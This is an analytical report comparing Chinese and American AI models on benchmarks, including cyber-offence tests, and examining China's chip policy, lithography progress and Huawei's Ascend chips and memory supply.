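For these tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American companies' outer safeguards, which members of the public cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The results therefore compare what the two countries' models can do, which is what parity of access requires, but do not show which model would be more useful to a criminal. The simulated network also had no defenders.

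The cyber gap is not unusually large when measured in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A shorter lag does not necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability, because the American models were improving so quickly at hacking that a few months could separate a model that never took full control of its target from one that did so half the time.

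### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that the lag depends on the type of work. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. The model's overall ability matched that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. In cybersecurity it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of about four months.

Z.ai again gave a more favorable assessment, placing GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were then between three weeks and two months old. On the private PortBench tasks, however, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

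Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base model, so any improvement came from further training. According to Z.ai's figures in KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which requires turning a flaw into a working attack, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

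CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on its own version of ExploitBench. Scores can change considerably with different test software, but if even half of that improvement is real, Z.ai closed much of the gap in two months.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the American releases of November 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October 2026 and did better against its American rivals than any earlier open-weight model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gave its score on Artificial Analysis's main index as 55. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

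The index combines ten tests, covering areas that include office work, coding and science. Kimi K3.1 Pro produced 150 million tokens to answer them, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Some of its quality therefore came from generating more tokens.

*Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) compares the model with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, using results that Moonshot assembled. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 51.7 on long coding projects, ahead of Opus 5.5 at 46.3 and Astra at 42.5, but only 38.1 on scientific computing, where Opus 5.5 scored 63.3 and Astra 68.1. The scientific computing result is more convincing because Moonshot had little reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness.

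This near-parity lasted only weeks. By 4 December, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had released new models, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its score had also dropped to 46 or 47, although the model had not changed. Kimi K3's score had similarly fallen from 57 in July to 44 in October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Scores from different months are not comparable, and the gaps between models are only roughly comparable.

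A harder test gave similar results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law and AI research. In late November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. The best model from any other company, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 10.9%. Astra's and Fable's safety filters blocked some of the tasks, so the true gap is probably larger.

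In these results, the best Chinese models were well behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but so were Google's, even though Google is one of the richest American companies and is not short of chips. The lead at the very top belongs to two firms more than to American industry as a whole, so there is reason to be cautious about reading the results as a ranking of countries.

The next Chinese releases will show whether the gap narrows again, as it has after earlier American ones.

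### Models that nobody outside can test

Almost all these comparisons are of released models, and American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is wider than the published one. If an American lab waits four months to release a model and a Chinese lab waits one, the gap between their best models is three months longer than the gap between their released ones.

American companies also restrict some released models. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while security partners tested it, then let anyone download them. A government can get early access to its own companies' models, so unreleased models may matter more than public ones for military purposes.

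### Whether CAISI is a fair judge

Critics can reasonably call CAISI an interested party, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on chips. A finding that Chinese models are well behind helps officials who want to show that the controls work, and it helps American companies that compete with cheap Chinese models.

They can also point to political pressure. In August, the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) published a letter to the commerce secretary from their senior member, Ro Khanna. He asked about press reports that the White House had ousted two CAISI leaders within months and that CAISI had been blocked from publishing assessments. He also complained that CAISI no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models. Khanna worried that the government was telling the public too little about Chinese AI, not that it was underrating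 Chinese models, but selective publication could distort the picture in either direction.

CAISI's published methods address part of the criticism. It committed to its tests before seeing V4 Pro's results, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that the model was running properly. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised scores by 5–10%. It also reported findings that favoured the Chinese companies, such as that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven tests.

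These precautions make it unlikely that CAISI picked tests to embarrass DeepSeek, but outsiders cannot see what CAISI left unpublished or check its private tests. Epoch AI's scores are the best available check. They place V4 Pro just below GPT-5, the model CAISI matched it with, and GLM-5.2 within the margin of error of GPT-5.2. Epoch AI's scores may rely on some of the same tests as CAISI's, but Epoch AI is not a government office, and its results give no sign that CAISI exaggerated the lag.

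### Distillation and borrowed ability

American labs and the White House have accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Distillation saves a lab much of the work of finding or writing good examples, especially of long reasoning and tool use. Kimi K3 tends to call itself Claude, which could be because Moonshot trained it on Claude's answers. But the internet now contains a great deal of text that Claude wrote, so K3 could also have learned to do this from ordinary web pages.

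The test results do not settle how much Chinese labs gained from distillation either. Distillation would help most on tasks like the ones a lab copied, which could explain why V4 Pro scored well on familiar tests and poorly on private ones, but ordinary tuning for public tests could explain that too. Kimi K3's second place on private office tasks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to explain by copying alone. The only model that beat it, Claude Fable 5, had come out five weeks earlier. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stage of training, but had little time to build a whole model around them.

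Hacking is a better test of whether Chinese labs depend on copying American models, because American companies restrict access to the models that are strongest at it. If the labs do depend on copying, their models should be weakest at skills that are hard to copy. Kimi K3 fits that prediction, since it did not take full control on any ExploitBench task. GLM-5.3 scored much higher a month later, which would count against the prediction if outside testers confirm the score.

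A short lag counts as parity of access even if Chinese labs achieve it by copying American models, and an American company cannot take back weights that are already on someone else's computers. But that parity would be fragile, because a lab that relies on copying has to wait for its rival's next release. If American labs withheld their best models for a year, that lab's lag would grow by roughly a year. A country that could improve its models only while its rival kept selling access would not meet RAND's threshold for a peer. A Chinese model that matched an American one before anyone outside the American company could use it would be good evidence that Chinese labs do not depend on copying.

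## China's state programme for making its own chips and chipmaking machines

A lab that trains its models on Nvidia chips depends on sales from the United States, much as a lab that distils Claude depends on Anthropic. If China's chip supply ever matches America's, the state programme to replace foreign chips will be a large part of the reason.

### Targets, funds and tax relief

The State Council's 2014 guidelines called for mass production of 16- and 14-nanometre chips by 2020 and for China to be among the world leaders in every main part of the industry by 2030. China met the first goal when SMIC began making 14-nanometre chips in late 2019. Made in China 2025 added the much harder goal of meeting 70% of the country's demand for chips from domestic production by the end of 2025. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* puts public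 spending on the effort at $150 billion. The main American equivalent, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, authorised about $52.7 billion.

Much of the Chinese money passes through a national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, which buys stakes in companies. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. A third round in 2024 raised 344 billion yuan, or $49 billion, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The first round went mainly to chip factories, and the later ones put more into equipment and materials. The three rounds total a little under $100 billion, but the third runs until 2039 and most of its money has probably not been spent yet.

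Tax rules also favour more advanced chips. Since 2020, companies that make chips at 28 nanometres or below and plan to operate for more than 15 years have been exempt from corporate income tax for ten years, starting with their first profitable year. The exemption helps successful factories much more than struggling ones.

According to DW, the five-year plan of March 2026 plays down the earlier goal of chip dominance and treats chips as one layer of a system that also includes models, cloud computing and applications. But the Communist Party's recommendations for the plan, made in October 2025, had called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits. The milder tone is weak evidence that Beijing cares less about chips, because it has never published some of its strictest rules.

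### Central goals and provincial rivalry

Beijing sets the direction and leaves much of the work to provinces and cities, which compete with one another. American Affairs describes how this works in AI. A province that wants national money usually has to add its own, and its officials then need to show results. They win promotion through visible achievements in the industries Beijing has chosen. When a policy succeeds in one place, officials elsewhere copy it.

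The same incentives apply to chips. In January 2026 Zhejiang province set a target of designing and making chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years, following similar efforts in Shanghai and Shenzhen, according to CSIS. The city of Beijing refunds 40% of an AI company's computing costs if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign. Central and local governments have also pressed Hua Hong, a foundry that used to make only older chips, to move into advanced production, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026).

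Rivalry helps bad ideas find backers as well as good ones. Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), founded in Wuhan in 2017, is the best-known failure. Its founders had little experience of chipmaking, but they promised a 128-billion-yuan foundry for 14- and 7-nanometre chips and won the support of a district government. They hired a former head of research at TSMC and bought a DUV machine from ASML. By the end of 2019 the project had reportedly absorbed 15.3 billion yuan, more than $2 billion. The company then ran short of cash and pledged the unused ASML machine as security for a loan of about 580 million yuan. The district took over the company in 2020 and dismissed the staff in early 2021, and HSMC never sold a chip.

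A district government had no engineers who could judge the plan, and its officials had little reason to doubt a project that would have greatly advanced their careers. In October 2020 the national planning agency complained that companies with no experience, technology or skilled staff were entering the chip industry, and warned that local governments would have to answer for serious losses.

### Making factories buy Chinese

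For years, money did little to help Chinese toolmakers, because chip factories did not want their machines. One faulty machine can ruin wafers that have been through hundreds of steps, so factory managers have good reason to keep buying proven foreign models. But toolmakers cannot improve their machines without data from working factories. A former employee of Naura, China's largest chip equipment company, told Reuters that foundries such as SMIC "would not really give Chinese firms a chance" before the United States tightened its restrictions in 2023.

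The government has since pushed buyers towards domestic products, mostly through private instructions. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Beijing is also directly pressing AI companies to use more Chinese chips, according to *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* (Liu, 2026).

The strictest rule applies to chipmakers seeking approval to build or expand a plant. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters in December 2025 that these companies had to show, through their procurement tenders, that at least half of the equipment would be Chinese. The authorities usually reject applications that fall short. They would prefer a much higher share, and one of the people said they were eventually aiming for 100%.

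The rule is less strict than it sounds. Officials relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese firms do not yet make everything a factory needs. Lithography machines account for about a fifth to a quarter of a typical factory's equipment spending, so a company could meet the requirement and still buy all of them from ASML.

The rule does affect machines that the United States and its allies still allow China to buy. A factory may have to choose a Chinese tool over a better foreign one and accept higher costs or more faulty chips, while the Chinese toolmaker gains a customer and data from real production. Naura's etching machines had recently gone into use in 14-nanometre production, and the company was already testing them on SMIC's 7-nanometre line. One source attributed this partly to the rule.

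### How to calculate a self-sufficiency rate

The basic formula is simple:

self-sufficiency rate = chips made in China ÷ chips used in China

CSIS estimates that China's chip self-sufficiency rate was about 30% in 2025, against a target of 70%. Other estimates are much higher or lower, often because analysts count different things.

Counting chips by number rather than value makes China look far more self-sufficient. According to official figures for 2024, factories in China made about 451 billion chips, and the country imported 549 billion and exported 298 billion. China therefore used about 702 billion chips, and domestic output equalled 64% of that. But this measure counts a washing-machine chip the same as an Nvidia processor worth tens of thousands of dollars. Wang (2026), in *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade*, puts output at 484 billion chips in 2025, up from 109 billion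 in 2015. That growth is impressive, but we can infer little from it about AI chips.

Some of the chips made in China come from foreign-owned factories, including those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. The research firm IC Insights estimated that in 2021 factories in China made chips worth 16.7% of the country's market, but that companies with headquarters in China made only 6.6%. A foreign-owned factory provides jobs and chips in normal times, but its owner may have to obey American export rules. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to whether China could supply itself during a long contest with the United States.

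A self-sufficiency rate measured by value can also change without any change in production. TechNews' *2026 年中國半導體市場規模上看 8,120 億美元，記憶體市場將暴增 262.9%* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Omdia that China's chip market will grow by 92.9% to $812 billion in 2026, mainly because of memory. That implies a 2025 market of about $421 billion, 30% of which would be $126 billion. If the value of Chinese production rose by half in 2026, to $189 billion, the rate would still fall from 30% to 23%.

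Finally, some estimates cover only certain kinds of chip. The table sets the most recent ones beside the targets for 2025.

| What is counted | Chinese share | Year | Target for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips | About 30% (CSIS) | 2025 | 70% |
| Chipmaking equipment | About 35% (CSIS) | 2025 | 30% |
| AI chips, by shipments | More than 50%, a forecast by Goldman Sachs | 2026 | None |
| Chips from advanced processes | 66%, a forecast | 2035 | None |

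The AI chip forecast comes from DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026). It counts chips, not computing power in H100e, so it does not mean that China makes half of the AI computing power it needs. A chip designed by a Chinese company can also count as domestic even if it contains foreign memory. And the Chinese share rises whenever Beijing or Washington blocks imports, even if Chinese factories make no more chips.

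The 66% forecast in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) implies that in 2035 China would still import about a third of the advanced chips it uses.

### Which machines China can make

China beat its target for equipment but missed its target for chips by a wide margin. Chinese tools made up 35% of the equipment installed at the country's fabs in 2025, up from about 25% a year earlier, according to Wang (2026, *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*). That figure is an average, and the share varies widely between the steps of chipmaking.

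| Step | What the machine does | Main Chinese suppliers | Chinese share of the home market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Prints the pattern | Aishengna, SMEE, Yuliangsheng | Close to zero for the types used in advanced chips |
| Etching | Removes material to carve the pattern | Naura, AMEC | About 40% |
| Deposition | Adds very thin layers of material | Naura, Piotech | About 40% |
| Inspection | Measures the layers and finds defects | Skyverse | Single digits in estimates from the early 2020s |
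| Cleaning and removal of the light-sensitive coating | Prepares the wafer for the next step | Naura | About 50% |

The shares for etching and deposition come from CSIS, which thinks they probably reflect sales to factories making older chips. For example, Naura reportedly supplies 60% of the furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. Chinese toolmakers' shares are presumably lower at more advanced nodes.

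Strength in etching and deposition partly makes up for weakness in lithography. A foundry can make finer lines with a DUV machine by printing a line, covering it with a thin film, and etching the film away everywhere except on the line's two sides. It then removes the original line, leaving two thinner ones. Repeating the process gives four. Each repetition needs more deposition and etching but no better lithography machine, so a country without EUV needs especially large numbers of the tools that Naura and AMEC make.

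China's weakness in inspection tools is more serious than their small share of spending suggests. Engineers need to find defects before they can fix the process that causes them, so poor inspection tools make it harder to raise yield. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, lists high-end measurement, lithography and the most advanced processes as areas where China has not closed the gap.

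A chipmaking machine built in China may also need foreign materials. Chinese suppliers have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that the most advanced DUV machines use, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

### The first Chinese immersion machines

In the most advanced DUV machines, called immersion machines, a layer of water between the lens and the wafer helps print finer patterns. SMIC uses these machines to make its 7-nanometre chips. ASML has 98.7% of the world market for them, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

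In July 2026 a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that China had begun mass-producing its own immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) names the maker as Shanghai Aishengna, which two state-owned shareholders set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan. The company has taken in teams from two older lithography companies, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. It reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. ASML makes about 130 a year, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

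Twenty machines a year would be useful. Chinese companies imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. But Aishengna's machine still needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan pointed out that a factory also needs high yield, speed, reliability over thousands of wafers and precise alignment of each layer with the ones below (overlay). Overlay is especially important for a foundry that exposes the same layer several times.

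The machines may not be fully Chinese either. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Yuliangsheng's machine, which SMIC and Huawei have been testing, uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells such lenses only to ASML. If Aishengna's machines need the same lenses, production could depend on how many its suppliers can find second-hand.

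Huawei has taken on the job of coordinating the industry. It invests in lithography suppliers and helps them get their machines into factories. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, described this as "a project management role". Factories have long been unwilling to try Chinese machines, but Huawei is an important enough customer to persuade them.

### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China has also built a prototype machine that produces EUV light, much sooner than experts had expected. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), which cites anonymous sources close to the project, reports that a team completed the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

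An EUV machine fires lasers at drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second. The tin turns into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius and gives off EUV light. Almost every material, including glass, absorbs this light, so the machine must direct it with extremely precise mirrors instead of lenses.

The prototype's light source worked, and a state research institute in Changchun managed to feed the light into the optical system. But the optics still needed a lot of work, and the machine had not produced a working chip. The main problem was that the team could not obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus.

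The project also relied heavily on foreign knowledge and parts. The team included former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and it used components from old ASML machines and export-restricted parts from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. One aim is to remove the United States from China's supply chains entirely, so a machine that depends on salvaged parts can only be a first step. About 100 recent graduates were taking components apart to learn how to reproduce them.

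The government's goal was to make working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Neither date refers to mass production. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers did not sell chips made with the technology until 2019. If China needed half as long, its first commercial chips would go on sale in about 2034.

Low and colleagues use ASML's history in more detail and conclude that forecasts should start from the late 2030s for EUV machines in large-scale commercial use, and from the mid-2030s for immersion machines capable of 7-nanometre production. China could be faster because it knows that EUV works and can study finished machines, or slower because it has to replace many of ASML's 5,100 suppliers. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030.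 Low and colleagues note that "pre-commercial" could have described ASML's EUV machines at any time between 2006 and 2019.

Later reports have added little. In August 2026 James still described an EUV prototype that had made no chips. In October Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, publicly confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

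The same month, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that the company claimed to have made it with 90% Chinese parts and that it was three to five years from mass production. It produced 15 watts, compared with about 250 watts for the source in ASML's first high-volume production machines, so each exposure would take about 17 times as long.

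Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts in South Korea doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within ten years. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University thought the announcements might be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that their restrictions were pointless. He recalled an earlier Chinese claim about a DUV machine and said he had yet to hear of anyone using that machine in mass production. The Shenzhen prototype is somewhat better evidence of progress than the light source, because China kept the prototype secret until Reuters found out about it.

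### Is the money well spent?

Critics can point to the missed 70% target, to HSMC and to corruption in the national fund. In 2022 Chinese investigators detained several people who had managed the fund's money, including its president, Ding Wenwu. If managers chose investments for personal gain, the fund lost more than the money they stole, because some of its investments went to the wrong companies.

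The 70% target was never realistic, so missing it is less damning than it looks. CSIS's estimate of $150 billion since 2014 comes to less than $15 billion a year, while TSMC alone invested about $30 billion in 2024. No country could have built an entire chip industry, including its own version of ASML, for that amount.

Supporters of the programme can point to companies that now sell useful machines. Naura's revenue rose by 30% in the first half of 2025 and AMEC's by 44%. Naura has also developed replacements for worn parts in etching machines that the American manufacturer Lam Research can no longer service in China, an ability that would matter in a long contest.

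The Chinese chip industry's profits are weaker evidence. They rose 18.5-fold, according to Li, but the AI boom has raised chip demand and prices everywhere. Hsiao attributes the Chinese foundries' full factories and higher prices largely to Chinese customers. These results don't show that the foundries could compete outside their protected home market.

State direction seems to have worked best in etching and cleaning, where foreign firms had already shown what to build and the main obstacle was that factories would not try Chinese tools. A purchasing rule can remove that obstacle, but it cannot produce parts as difficult to make as Zeiss's mirrors for lithography machines. Provincial rivalry also suits the cheaper tools better, since several companies can try and most can fail at an affordable cost. Leading-edge foundries and lithography machines are so expensive that duplicated attempts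 waste money and scarce engineers.

Beijing appears to have drawn the same conclusion, because Aishengna combines teams that used to work for separate companies. Combining them saves effort but leaves fewer competitors to expose a bad design. Orders from SMIC will not prove that Aishengna's machines are good, because the state can tell SMIC to place them. It would be stronger evidence if SMIC used the machines for its most advanced chips while it could still buy ASML's.

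## How good China's AI chips are and how many it can make

Until China's own lithography machines are good enough, SMIC has to make AI chips with the immersion DUV machines it has bought from ASML. These can produce 7-nanometre-class chips and somewhat more advanced ones, but production is slow and many chips are defective, which affects how Huawei designs its processors. In 2026, though, Huawei's output depended more on how much fast memory it could get than on what SMIC could make.

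### How SMIC prints 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines

The finest pattern a machine can print in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light, λ, and the numerical aperture of its lens, NA, which measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus:

smallest distance between lines = 2k × λ ÷ NA

The factor k depends on the rest of the process and is rarely below 0.28 in practice. For an immersion DUV machine, λ is 193 nanometres and NA is 1.35, so a single exposure can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometres apart. The closest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip are only about 40 nanometres apart, so SMIC has to make such a layer from two patterns, with the lines of one in the gaps of the other. At the 5-nanometre class, where the closest wires are about 30 nanometres apart, even two patterns are not enough. TSMC can print the same layers with a single EUV exposure.

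Each extra exposure slows production and must line up with the last one to within a few nanometres, or wires that should be separate will touch.

The extra steps also raise D, the number of defects per square centimetre in the yield formula, Y = e^(−A·D). If 20 extra exposures each added 0.005 defects per square centimetre, D would rise by 0.1. SMIC does not publish its D, but 0.3 is a reasonable illustration. Epoch AI's example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield implies a D of 0.26.

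| With 0.3 defects per square centimetre | 665 mm² die (Ascend 910C) | 400 mm² die (Ascend 950) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dies that work | 14% | 30% |
| Dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer | About 80 | About 143 |
| Working dies per wafer | 11 | 43 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 5 | 21 |

On these assumptions, the smaller dies give Huawei about four times as many chips from each wafer. However, each chip has 40% less silicon for arithmetic.

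The few reported yields are consistent with this. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* cites a Bloomberg report that only about 20% of the largest dies work at Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer that relies on SMIC. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, the formula gives a 20% yield for a die of about 540 square millimetres. Tom's Hardware contrasts Cambricon's yield with yields above 60% in test runs of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, but test chips are usually small. At the defect rate assumed for SMIC, a 100-square-millimetre die would have a yield of 74%.

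If a defect falls in one of a die's many arithmetic cores, the company can switch off that core and sell the die as a slower chip. Huawei probably does this with the Ascend 950, which the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood lists in his notes as having versions with 36, 32 and 28 cores.

A foundry with low yields can still make many chips if it uses more wafers. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At 21 chips a wafer, 1.5 million Ascend 950s a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month, a tenth of SMIC's capacity for 2026. With the larger dies, they would take nearly 40% of it. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also concludes that smaller dies and advanced packaging could give Chinese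 companies reasonable yields and large volumes.

Huawei seems more concerned about capacity. Richard Yu, the head of its consumer business, said that China's advanced factories could not meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips, according to 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026). Both views could be right, since SMIC may have enough wafers for the AI chips that Huawei can fit with memory, but phones use many of the same production lines and sell in much larger numbers.

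### The Ascend 950 beside Nvidia's H100 and B300

The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies. The 950PR, designed for prefill, has slower memory than the 950DT, which is designed for decode and training.

| | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia H100 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First available | Early 2026 | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 |
| Highest peak speed, trillion operations a second | 2,000 (4-bit) | 2,000 (4-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 13,500 (4-bit) |
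| Memory, gigabytes | 128 | 144 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 1.6 | 4 | 3.35 | 8 |

The 950DT moves data slightly faster than the H100 but does half as much arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. It reaches the H100's top speed by working with 4-bit numbers, which are too imprecise for some work, especially training.

The Ascend 950 is slower than the older 910C at calculations with 16-bit numbers. The 910C performs about 780 trillion of these operations a second, based on Huawei's figures for a full system, while Lockwood gives 547 trillion for the best version of the 950DT. Huawei gave up some speed to get more working dies, and partly made up for the loss by adding support for shorter numbers, which the 910C cannot use as efficiently.

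How Huawei's and Nvidia's chips compare per dollar depends on what Huawei's 950DT costs. Epoch AI assumed about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. At that price, the B300 offers more than six times as much peak arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice the bandwidth.

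A few days earlier, AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) had cited a Taiwanese report that DeepSeek was ordering 160,000 of the same chips for an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. DeepSeek may have received a large discount, or the estimate may be wrong. Chinese companies cannot legally buy a B300, so these comparisons are of little use for predicting what they will choose. They are more useful for estimating how much more China has to spend to get the same amount of compute.

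### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei does not claim that one of its Ascend chips can match one Nvidia chip. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), a speech on the company's plans, that mainland China's chipmaking processes would lag "for a relatively long time". Huawei would instead join many chips into what it calls a SuperPoD, which works like a single computer.

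The Atlas 950 SuperPoD, planned for the last quarter of 2026, will hold up to 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's next rack. That rack contains 72 chips, so Huawei would be using 114 times as many, and by its own comparison each Nvidia chip would do as much as about 17 Ascends.

Adding chips helps only if they spend their time calculating rather than waiting for data. Inside Nvidia's current 72-chip rack, every chip can send 0.9 terabytes a second to any other, even when all are sending at once. Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix system works the same way at 0.4 terabytes a second. But according to Epoch AI, Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to a SuperPoD. Each chip can put about a terabyte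 a second into the network, but messages to distant chips pass through shared switches that may be congested. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how much this slows the system.

Mixture-of-experts models suit the layered design well. Each contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip holds fewer of them, and the messages between chips are mostly very short. Models that constantly exchange large amounts of data between distant chips would gain much less.

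Larger systems also use more power and break down more often. IEEE ComSoc, an engineers' communications society, calls power consumption the other shortcoming of the SuperPoDs. Lockwood reports that a planned 4,096-chip successor would have needed 48,000 standard optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light. If each module lasted 100 years on average, one would still fail about every 18 hours. Huawei has designed a larger part that cuts the number to 5,500.

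Customers are nevertheless buying the smaller systems, which have up to 384 chips each. By September 2026 Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 of them, up from 300 a year earlier.

### Software and training

The share of a chip's peak speed that users get depends heavily on software. Epoch AI cites a test in which the same Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Lockwood cites a report that DeepSeek got about 60% of an H100's performance from a 910C when running models, although the 910C's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 79% of the H100's.

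The software gap could narrow faster than the chipmaking gap. Huawei promised to make most of CANN open source by the end of 2025, so outside programmers can fix its faults. DeepSeek has since released tools that let developers use the same code on Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to 虎嗅网. Chinese labs short of compute have a strong reason to improve the software, and every lab with Ascend chips can then use those improvements.

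Chinese labs so far seem more ready to run models on domestic chips than to train models on them. Analysts told AP that training in China still often relied on American chips (*Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). DIGITIMES reported in August that Huawei's 910C had sold out but that domestic chips still could not fully replace Nvidia's H200 (Liang, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, 2026).

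### The memory shortage

Each 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and until 2026 almost all of them came from abroad. The United States announced limits on HBM sales to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. In total, Chinese companies acquired about 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

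Huawei used up most of its share of the stockpile in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the rest of the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese chipmakers would then have only what CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, can produce and what smugglers can bring in.

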